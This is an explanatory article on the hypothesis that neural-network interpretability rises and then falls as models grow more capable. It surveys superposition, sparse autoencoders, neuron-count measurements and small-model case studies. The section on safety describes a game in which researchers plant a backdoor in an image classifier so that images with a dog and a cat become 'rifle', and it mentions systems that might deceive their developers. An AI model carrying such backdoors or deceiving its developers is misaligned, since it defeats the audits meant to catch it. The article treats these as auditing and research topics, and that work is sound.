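# The inverted-U hypothesis: does interpretability rise and then fall as AI models grow more capable?

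## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The inverted-U hypothesis is a conjecture that the neural networks behind modern AI become easier for people to understand as they grow more capable, then harder again once they surpass human ability. On this view, weak networks are hard to understand because their internal concepts are muddled. Stronger networks are easier because their concepts are sharper and match ones that people use. Beyond human ability, the concepts stay sharp but no longer match ones that people use. A plot of ease of understanding against capability would therefore look like an upside-down U.

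Interpretability here means how well people can work out what a model computes by studying its inner workings rather than watching how it behaves. Chris Olah, who has studied the insides of neural networks at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic, sketched the curve in about 2017. It became known in AI safety when Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described it to readers worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all areas.

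### The four regions of the graph

Olah's graph plots interpretability against model strength, or how capable a model is. As model strength increases, interpretability falls, rises, and then falls again. Each stretch has a different explanation in terms of concepts.

The curve starts high. Hubinger's example of a model at this end is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a fixed coefficient and adding the results. A regression for house prices might add a fixed amount per square metre and subtract a fixed amount per kilometre from the station. Anyone who can read the coefficients understands the whole model.

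Interpretability then falls as models enter the "valley of confused abstractions", where "abstractions" means internal concepts. Models in the valley are too complicated to explain with a short list of coefficients, but they lack the capacity to represent the concepts their task requires, so they rely on substitutes that only roughly match those concepts. For example, a small image classifier with no room for a proper concept of a dog might use a blend of brown fur, background grass and two dark spots. The blend works often enough to persist through training, but it has no short description. Olah attributes the difficulty to the concept itself, so on his account better tools for examining it would not help much.

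A model with more capacity can represent the real category, so interpretability rises towards a peak where models use crisp abstractions, which are concepts with clear boundaries that closely match something real. Hubinger reports Olah's impression that better image models had clearer concepts, with InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less accurate AlexNet. Olah expected interpretability to keep rising until models reached roughly human-level performance.

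The graph labels the region past the peak "increasingly alien abstractions". The concepts there are as crisp as before and useful to the model, but people do not have them. In the comments under Hubinger's post, a reader asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would fall on the graph. Olah said that without inspecting the program he could offer only wild speculation. He guessed that it must contain abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could still grasp them with effort. He expected the whole downward slope to look like this, with concepts that take more and more work to absorb but are very useful to anyone who can. He did not describe a point at which understanding becomes impossible.

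The name "inverted U" fits only the valley, the peak and the alien slope, but the full curve also has a drop at the start. A tiny network that people find easy to read therefore does not contradict the hypothesis, since it may sit to the left of the valley. This also makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance where the valley begins.

### From a talk to a safety argument

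Hubinger published the post on 1 November 2019, when Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on interpreting image networks. The post came out of long exchanges between the two, but Hubinger warned at the top that everything in it was his interpretation of Olah's views and might not match them. Olah replied underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He asked readers to credit the ideas to a wider circle of researchers around Distill, the online journal he had founded, but added that not all of them would agree with him about safety.

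Rohin Shah reached nearly the same view separately. Summarising an interview of his own in the Alignment Newsletter, he predicted that AI systems would become more interpretable as they came to use human concepts, and that sufficiently intelligent ones would eventually find better concepts that are alien to people. Shah noted that the interview took place before Olah's views were in print. Unlike Olah, he also gave a rough number for the turning point, saying that systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts people could understand. Neither man was reporting a measurement, so their agreement shows little more than that the idea comes naturally to people in the field.

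Olah later wrote that "people shouldn't take this graph too seriously", in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about whether the diagram held for language models. He thought he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017, and said he had meant it as a vague intuition that might or might not be true. He still saw a loose pattern in which models become harder to understand and then easier, but he now listed several possible explanations for it, including the original one, confused abstractions. His examples all came from image models at or below the level of InceptionV1, so they provide no evidence about the alien slope, which has been the most speculative part of the graph from the start.

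### A network as readable code

The graph rests on a stronger belief, that very strong interpretability is possible at all. Hubinger names this as one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety. Olah compares such interpretability to compilation in reverse. A compiler translates source code that a programmer can read into machine instructions that almost nobody can. Olah thought people could translate a trained network, whose workings are millions of bare numbers, back into code that a person could follow. The code might be on the scale of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would describe what the network really does, whereas much other interpretability work only approximates the network's behaviour in particular cases. He thought this was possible because networks do seem to learn meaningful features, and a sufficiently patient team could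 inspect every unit.

Elhage and colleagues still used the comparison in 2021 to define the aims of the field, likening the researcher to a programmer who recovers readable source code from a compiled program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the passage.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Hubinger's post, doubted that it made sense to rewrite a network as readable code, because networks work with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel is discrete. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied with a working definition of faithfulness, under which the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no effect on its final accuracy. He didn't require an exact match, because rounding errors in computer arithmetic make one nearly impossible. His definition leaves room to round the network's numbers and delete those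 that make no difference. Goh answered the objection about continuity by pointing out that people understand numerical algorithms well, including hand-written ones for matching points between images.

If readable code exists for every network, the open question is how hard it is to produce. Hubinger presents the curve as Olah's view of how that difficulty changes as models get stronger. Someone can believe that such code exists and still reject the curve, for instance by expecting the difficulty simply to rise with size. Someone can also accept the curve without believing that such code always exists, because concepts might well become crisper up to human level even if a complete translation is impossible.

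Two of the leading teams have since moved away from complete translation as a goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from a long-term programme of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work that could help safety within about 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that a growing number of incidents need investigating now, so the change is partly about urgency and does not show that complete translation is impossible.

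### The conclusion for safety

The curve was attractive in 2019 because, as Hubinger concluded, if the graph or something like it is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not very far past it.

Olah put auditing first among the uses of interpretability. Before releasing a system, its developers would look inside to check that it had learned what they intended, and would discard it and try again if it had not. His team practised with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. An audit is most useful when the system is capable enough to do damage. On Olah's curve, the tools would also work best at about that point, provided the system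 is not actively trying to deceive its developers.

Hubinger noted that the drop in interpretability past the peak is less worrying to anyone who expects AI to improve gradually, presumably because developers would then have some time to work with systems near the peak before much stronger ones arrived. Hubinger also suspected that the drop appears only if we assume a human inspects the model without help, and that it might disappear with an amplified overseer, a person who uses AI assistants to understand more than they could alone.

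Olah's graph is less encouraging for another of his hopes. He liked the idea of "microscope AI", a model that people never allow to act and instead examine internally to find out what it has learned about the world. People would learn the most from superhuman models, but his graph places those models where interpretability is falling.

Daniel Filan, reviewing the post in a later forum retrospective, thought the safety case relied too heavily on crisp concepts. A system's concepts may be easy to understand but hard to find by examining its parts. For example, people easily grasp each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from neural wiring and chemical levels. The objection applies to the 2019 argument's assumption that an inspector can find concepts if they are clear, not to the shape of the curve.

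### The parts an inspector looks for

To translate a network into code, someone has to decide what its parts are. Most of the vocabulary for those parts comes from *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1.

A *neuron* is a computing unit whose output is one number. In InceptionV1, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces any negative result with zero. One neuron gives a large output when the image contains a dog's head, whichever way the head faces.

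A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, as with the dog's head, but often it corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a combination of neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or an image shows it. When the researchers increased this feature's activation, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

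A *circuit* is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a car detector in InceptionV1 uses earlier features to detect wheels at the bottom of an image patch and windows at the top. A claim about a circuit can be tested, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

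Other neurons, called *polysemantic neurons*, respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known one, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues explain that such neurons make a network harder to interpret because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

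*Superposition* is the leading explanation for such neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, which for a layer of neurons means more features than neurons. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, the network can store its car feature across neurons that mainly detect dogs, and later layers can still tell the two apart. The network can fit many features this way because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The drawback is that features that share neurons interfere with each other.

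A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it has several meanings, without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Exactly one of four features, A to D, is present at a time, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right word whenever A is present and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

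A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network that researchers train to split a model's activations (the outputs of its neurons at a given moment) into many features, few of which are active at once. It approximates the list of activations **x** as a sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is the direction of one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant offset. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the sum of the *f*s, and the second penalty pushes most *f*s to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, and concentrated on a run that split those neurons into 4,096 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features.

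All of this assumes that networks pack features together, which is disputed. The original example of superposition in *Zoom In* was a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Nick Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread it. He says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, and that most neurons that look jumbled have one main function with related offshoots. A researcher who accepts this would study the neurons directly, while one who accepts superposition would first train a sparse autoencoder and study its features. The two could reach different conclusions about how interpretable the same model is.

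## How the choice of measure changes the shape of the curve

Olah's graph has no units on either axis. "Model strength" could mean a network's size, the computing power used to train it, its test scores, or its skill compared with a person's. "Interpretability" is at least as vague. The same models can produce a rising line under one choice of measures and a falling line under another, so the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone chooses a measure for each axis.

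### Measures of strength

The easiest measure of capability is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Within one family of models, whose developers use similar data and methods at every size, more parameters usually bring more capability. Across families, a model with more parameters can be less capable. InceptionV1 has about a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet yet classifies images more accurately, so in Olah's example, interpretability rises with capability but falls with parameter count. Parameter counts are also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their neurons into groups called experts and send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token.

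Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used in training, allows comparisons between model families, but it measures the resources used more than the ability that results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose benchmark scores come within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Models with similar ability can therefore be far apart on the compute axis.

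Task accuracy is closer to what "strength" suggests, but it covers one test at a time and can't distinguish between models that all score close to 100%. It also doesn't show how models compare with people, since a score of 80% might be far below human level on one test and far above it on another.

The choice of measure matters because the hypothesis puts the peak at roughly human level. No single parameter count or amount of compute corresponds to human level, since the amount a model needs to match people differs between tasks and falls as training methods improve. The peak can be located only by comparing models with people on the same task. Accuracy works if people have taken the same test, but it is then a measure of skill relative to people.

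Even this measure doesn't give each model a single position on the curve, because models are better at some things than others. The post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* illustrates this problem with GPT-3, a 2020 language model it describes as already superhuman in some respects. Such a model would be on both sides of the peak at once. One remedy is to draw a separate curve for each skill, which would put AlphaGo Zero past the peak for Go. That works less well for a general language model, where the same neuron may serve several skills.

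Most experiments on the question compare models of different sizes. These comparisons can show whether interpretability rises or falls with size, but finding how close a model is to the predicted turning point also requires comparing its skill with people's.

### Three meanings of interpretability

A person who calls a model interpretable may mean that its individual parts are legible: someone who looks at one neuron or feature can tell what it does. Human tests of vision features measure this, and so does Cammarata's rough estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one language model have one main job. (A neuron has two poles, its positive and its negative outputs.)

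Alternatively, the person may mean that people understand a large fraction of the model. An inspector could understand a hundred neurons perfectly and still know almost nothing about a network of a million. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* distinguishes "completeness", how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does, from "interpretability", how well people understand the explanation. The paper compares dividing AlexNet into single neurons with dividing it into principal components, which are the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study also found them easier to understand. The same network's height on Olah's graph would therefore depend on which parts the inspector chose.

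The third possible meaning is the total amount of capability people understand. In the forum discussion of the curve, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists in language models, because one-layer transformers (the smallest versions of the network design behind language models) are easier to interpret than large ones. A commenter wondered whether Olah's shape might return if the vertical axis were "total interpretable capabilities". People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. They might understand a smaller fraction of what a larger model does and still understand more in total.

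The total amount of capability that people understand can rise and then fall even if the fraction they understand only falls. Suppose people understand all 10 units of a tiny model's capability, 10% of a medium model's 1,000 units, and 0.1% of a huge model's 50,000 units. The fraction falls at every step, but the total goes from 10 units up to 100 and then down to 50. In general, the total rises as long as capability grows by a larger factor than the fraction shrinks.

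A hump of this kind would not support Olah's explanation for his curve, because it could appear even if models had no confused or alien concepts. It would also be hard to measure, since nobody in the discussion proposed a way to count capabilities.

Which quantity matters depends on what people want from interpretability. An auditor needs the fraction of the model that is understood to be high, because a dangerous mechanism could be in the rest. For microscope AI the total matters more, since people benefit from whatever they extract. A very large model could therefore be very useful as a microscope even if it is poorly suited to auditing.

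Madsen and colleagues report a curve that only rises. They train language models to make predictions partly through a prepared library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. As they increased training compute about a thousandfold, all their interpretability metrics improved. For instance, the models recognised the concepts in a text more accurately and relied on them for more of each prediction. These metrics mostly reflect how well a model fits the library, and they don't measure how many parts an inspector would have to study in an ordinary model trained without one.

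### Number of parts and effort per part

The work of understanding a whole model has two factors:

total effort = number of parts × effort per part

Here the parts are whatever units the inspector studies, such as neurons or features, and the effort per part is an average.

Olah's explanation is based on the effort needed to understand each part of a model, which is high for confused abstractions, lower for crisp ones and higher again for alien ones. The number of concepts plays no role, and Olah thought people could work through even a very large number with enough effort. Filan was less hopeful in his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He noted that Olah's team had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and he did not expect that approach to scale.

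As language models grow, the number of components in their circuits changes more than the algorithms those circuits carry out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) traces circuits in the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models' circuits had more components, but in the circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence, the overall algorithm stayed the same even when individual components changed.

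Cammarata describes a similar pattern in image models. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and judged all of them broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If his judgement is right, making the model larger adds neurons without making each one harder to interpret.

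An explanation can be long even when each of its parts is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so an explanation of even one fact has to cover many neurons. *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer* (2025) starts from the assumption, not a measured result, that language models are hard to interpret more because of "their sheer size" than because their components are complex.

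If the number of parts in a model grows 20-fold, the total effort to understand it falls only if the effort per part drops below a twentieth of what it was. Concepts could therefore become crisper up to human level, as Olah proposed, while the whole model kept getting harder to understand.

The formula leaves out factors that could raise or lower the total. An inspector also has to understand how parts interact, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. But someone who has worked out one car neuron will probably need less time for the next.

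### Neurons per token in 23 open models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, late November 2026) measures one version of "number of parts", the number of neurons a language model needs for each token. inneratom-ai kept the most strongly activated neurons, set the rest to zero, and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. They allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, the rise that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had measured in a single model. The study covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense, meaning that every token passes through all their neurons, and six are mixture-of-experts models.

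The study measures sparsity, meaning how many neurons matter for a prediction, which doesn't require anyone to understand what those neurons do. The author is little known, and the study was their first post on the forum where it appeared.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the 270-million-parameter model to 21.5% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Judged by share alone, the larger model looks simpler. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, from about 37,000 to about 1.33 million. The number needed per token is the total multiplied by the share:

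- smallest model: 37,000 × 37.9% ≈ 14,000 neurons
- largest model: 1.33 million × 21.5% ≈ 286,000 neurons

The number therefore rises about 20-fold. To hold it at 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1%.

Suppose the larger model's concepts are crisper, so each neuron takes half as much effort to understand. Total effort per token would still be about ten times higher, because 20.5 × ½ ≈ 10. The table shows the same calculation for the other dense families.

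| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons per token | Growth in neurons per token | Change in total effort if effort per neuron halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14K to 286K | 20.5× | 10× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31K to 187K | 6.1× | 3× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45K to 105K | 2.3× | 1.2× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121K to 170K | 1.4× | 0.7× |

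The number of neurons per token rises in every family, but more slowly than the number of parameters. In Granite, halving the effort per neuron would make the larger model easier to interpret overall. Granite's models span only a fourfold range of sizes, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen over a range as wide as Gemma's.

All these figures concern the explanation of one token. Different tokens use different neurons, so someone who wants to understand the whole model has to study every neuron, and the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many as the smallest. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about three working years for the smallest model and about 110 for the largest.

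Even the share of neurons kept depends on which neurons the researcher counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that handled each token, but they also kept all of a shared expert that every token passes through. inneratom-ai calculates that the same model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together and keeping only the strongest 12% is enough to stay within the 2.9% limit.

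Mixture-of-experts models also complicate measures of legibility. Their neurons can look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when researchers test them on the tokens the model sends to their expert. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens using a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied.

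An earlier academic study, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025), supports the main trend with a different test. It measured the largest share of activations that could be set to zero while a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine tasks. Gemma 3 1B needed about 50% of its roughly 180,000 neurons, or 89,000. Gemma 3 27B needed about 26% of its 1.33 million, or 345,000. The share of neurons needed again fell by about half, while the number rose almost fourfold.

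The share of neurons needed falls less regularly in other families. In Qwen2.5, the 3-billion-parameter model needed about 29% of its neurons and the 7-billion-parameter model about 39%. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute such deviations to uneven scaling of depth and width, which is especially pronounced in Qwen. They conclude that sparsity tends to increase with size but also depends on other factors.

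## Why weak models might be hard to interpret

Olah's valley concerns how much effort each neuron takes to understand, which neuron counts don't measure. In his original explanation, a weak model has no room for a concept, so it uses rough rules that are more complicated than the concept itself.

Suppose, for example, that a model has to decide whether a point lies inside a circle, but can only draw straight lines. Three numbers describe the circle, two for its centre and one for its radius. Training will place lines around the circle, because each line removes some errors. Eight lines take 16 numbers, an angle and a distance for each, and the octagon they form still gives wrong answers near its corners. The model keeps the octagon because training penalises errors but not long descriptions. Anyone who examined one of the lines alone would have little reason to think of a circle.

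More lines would give the octagon more sides but never make it a circle. The model would need a different operation, such as squaring distances, to use the three-number description. So "capacity" in Olah's explanation has to mean the ability to express the right concept, which extra parameters don't always provide.

### A digit classifier with and without a hidden layer

The smallest image models make the same point with real parameters. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 brightness values. The simplest network connects every pixel directly to ten outputs, one for each digit. Each output has 784 weights and one constant offset:

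10 × 784 + 10 = 7,850 parameters

Ten pictures, one for each digit, explain the whole network. Each picture is a template made by arranging the digit's 784 weights in an image the same size as the input. The template for a 0 has positive weights around a ring and negative weights in the middle, so ink in the middle counts against a 0.

Now add a hidden layer, a row of 30 neurons between the pixels and the outputs:

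30 × 784 + 30 + 10 × 30 + 10 = 23,860 parameters

The network has only three times as many parameters and is more accurate, but it has 30 templates, one per hidden neuron, instead of one per digit. Each template affects the scores for all ten digits. One might raise the scores for 3 and 5, lower the score for 0, and slightly change the other seven. To explain why the network chose a 7, a person has to add up the contributions of all 30 templates.

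The contributions also change from image to image. If the hidden neurons replace negative results with zero, as InceptionV1's do, some are off for any given image. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network behaves like the simpler one, with a single template for each digit. But 30 neurons have about a billion (2³⁰) possible on-off patterns, and each pattern produces its own ten templates. MNIST's 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of those patterns, which is still far more than anyone could study.

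Neither network can represent a 7 the way a person might describe it, as a horizontal stroke that meets a slanted one. Every weight belongs to a fixed pixel, so if the digit moves a few pixels to the left, different weights apply. The simpler network is still easy to read, so lacking the right concept isn't enough to make a model hard to interpret. On this account, a model becomes hard to interpret when it can combine many rough rules but still can't express the concept that would replace them.

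### Olah's ladder of image models

In his comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah gave this pair of digit networks as the first two steps of a longer sequence. The third step is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image so that the same weights can detect a stroke anywhere.

| Network | Training images | Olah's impression |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | handwritten digits | easy to understand |
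| One hidden layer | handwritten digits | very hard |
| Larger convolutional networks | digits, or small colour photographs | perhaps slightly easier, with some clear filters |
| AlexNet | ImageNet photographs | noticeably easier, with quite a few readable neurons |
| InceptionV1 | ImageNet photographs | noticeably easier still |

Olah warned that these observations were qualitative, "not rigorous" and "not systematic". They came from one expert's experience with models that differ in several ways. Between the second step and the fourth, the network becomes larger and deeper, it changes from fully connected to convolutional, and its training data changes from digits to photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Any of these changes could have made the neurons easier to read.

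Olah listed limited capacity, overfitting, superposition, and interactions between these as possible causes. He also noted that the pattern might be specific to vision models, or even to the ones he studied. He suspected that several of these explanations were involved.

### Overfitting

An overfitted model has learned quirks of its training examples as well as general patterns. On this explanation, the digit network is hard to interpret because its data are too easy and too few. Training passes over the same 60,000 images many times, and some hidden neurons come to respond to particular images. ImageNet is larger and harder, so networks trained on it overfit less and their neurons are easier to interpret.

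For a network of fixed size, more varied training data should make interpretation easier if the problem is overfitting, but shouldn't help much if the problem is capacity.

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect evidence for overfitting. The researchers trained language models on text that was mostly new but included a small portion repeated many times. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making up a tenth of all training text, an 800-million-parameter model performed only about as well as a model half its size. The researchers suspect that memorising the repeated text used up much of the model's capacity.

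The damage was worst in a mechanism that interpretability researchers already understood. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This lets a model continue a passage it has already seen once, whatever the subject. Hernandez and colleagues tested this ability on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, copied 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training text consisted of repeats, at the most harmful rate of repetition, models copied as poorly as ones a third of their size. Their general predictions worsened as if they had lost at most 15% of their size, and a direct measure of their induction heads fell as if they had lost about 32%.

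Overfitting can weaken a clean, general mechanism while overall performance barely changes. The study did not ask people to interpret whatever replaced the mechanism, so it does not show that memorised material is harder to interpret.

Repeated training text can produce a valley in performance without any confused concepts. When a tenth of the text was repeated 1,220 times, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about half their size. Smaller models suffered less, presumably because they could not memorise the repeated text, and a model with a billion parameters performed like one about 80% of its size because it had capacity to spare. With 122 repeats, the worst damage came at around a billion parameters instead. If interpretability rises and falls with performance, the location of its valley would also depend on the data rather than on model size alone.

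The modular-addition network that Neel Nanda and colleagues decoded in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) is a cleaner case because its size never changes. It first memorises its training examples, then develops a general method that people can write down after many more passes over the same data, although it had enough capacity for that method from the start.

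### Superposition

Superposition, in which features share neurons, would make neurons hard to interpret even if the features were clear. On this explanation, the later models in Olah's sequence are easier to interpret because they have more neurons for their features, so fewer neurons have to be shared.

If a weak model's concepts are confused, no tool will find clear ones. But if the concepts are instead in superposition, a sparse autoencoder could in principle separate them, and the valley in interpretability would come from studying neurons one at a time.

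There is some evidence that separation works in InceptionV1. Its early layers contain neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but there are gaps in the orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors in those gaps that no one had noticed by looking at individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with fewer meanings. But InceptionV1 is at the readable end of Olah's sequence, so the result doesn't show whether the same method would make the one-hidden-layer digit network clearer.

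A feature spread over several neurons doesn't prove superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can acquire several meanings. In the simplest, a network has no more features than neurons, and its features are all at right angles to each other, but their directions don't line up with individual neurons. For example, one feature could be the sum of neurons A and B, and another the difference between them. Both neurons would look mixed even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. This could also explain missing curve detectors.

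Olah thought superposition mattered most in language models, because their features are typically active much less often than those of vision models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, disagrees about where it occurs, and expects something like it in the residual stream (the list of numbers that a transformer's layers read from and add to) but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The argument concerns models at or near full capacity, where a shortage of neurons should cause the most sharing.

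### When the causes combine

Overfitting and superposition could reinforce each other. A neuron or direction that responds to one memorised image is almost never active, and superposition works best for features that are rarely active. Overfitted features would then be hard to find mainly because the network packs so many of them together. Olah also suggested that a lack of capacity might lead a model to learn strange rules of thumb and pack them together in the same way.

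*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan et al., 2023) describes a toy network that shows how the first interaction could work. The network compresses inputs with thousands of possible features into two dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. When the researchers trained it on a handful of examples, it gave each example its own direction, spaced evenly around a circle. When they trained it on a very large number of examples, it gave the evenly spaced directions to a few of the features instead. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither arrangement was tidy, and the network's errors on new inputs rose before falling again.

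Varying the amount of training data changed the network's arrangement, while its capacity stayed the same. Someone who expected each direction to stand for a feature would have been confused by the network trained on few examples, even though its internal organisation was regular. The experiment used only two dimensions and artificial data, so it shows that such a valley is possible, but not that it explains Olah's sequence.

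### Small language models that people can read

In the same forum discussion as Olah's comment, Nanda objected that tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret, unlike tiny image models. If he is right, small language models are an exception to the claim that small models are hard to interpret.

His best example is the modular-addition network. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's weights and activations:

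1. The network turns each number, *a* and *b*, into a position on a circle, using cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*.
2. It combines them to find the position of the sum, using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

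With a single value of *k*, one of the wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds the scores for several values of *k*. Each value gives scores close to 1 to different wrong answers, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. When the researchers removed the components for those values of *k*, the network stopped working.

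Nanda guessed that discrete inputs, such as whole numbers or words, suit clean, logical methods, while image models are confusing because they need many parameters to turn raw pixels into anything meaningful. He added that he might be reading too much into a few cases.

The post's author replied that one-layer transformers could belong in the diagram's first, simple region, and the large language models of the time somewhere in the valley. A commenter agreed and suggested that the early peak might be a model that only counts which words a text contains, and that every language model so far has gone deeper into the valley.

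The reply fits the modular-addition network poorly. Unlike linear regression, the network has a hidden layer, and its weights look meaningless until someone describes them with sines and cosines. It is interpretable because its method is exactly right for its task. By Olah's reasoning, it belongs near the peak despite its tiny size, because it has enough capacity for the true concept. A small model can be interpretable if the concept it needs is also small, so this network is evidence against using size as the horizontal axis but not against the proposed mechanism.

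One-layer language models are a harder case for the mechanism, because English is far beyond their capacity. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that a one-layer transformer with no neurons, only attention components that use information from earlier tokens, amounts to a set of tables. One records which token tends to follow which, and others record how an earlier token changes the odds. A model that has learned "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because it can't take the earlier word and the preposition into account together.

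The model adopted this rough rule because it lacked capacity, as Olah described, and the rule makes mistakes that the real concept would avoid. But anyone can read the rule and predict its mistakes, so rough rules are not always confused.

Adding neurons makes even a one-layer language model much less readable. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored the model's neurons on a scale up to 14, and Cammarata recalls that the median score was 0. Nanda's contrast between images and language may therefore depend partly on which small transformers he had in mind. Inneratom-ai's finding that large transformers use more neurons per token somewhat supports his claim that they are harder to interpret, although the finding concerns only the number of parts.

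### InceptionV1 retrained

The most direct challenge to the capacity explanation comes from image models, where the idea began. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported on months of work with InceptionV1, the 2014 network he had studied with Olah. Early researchers had found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with modern architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

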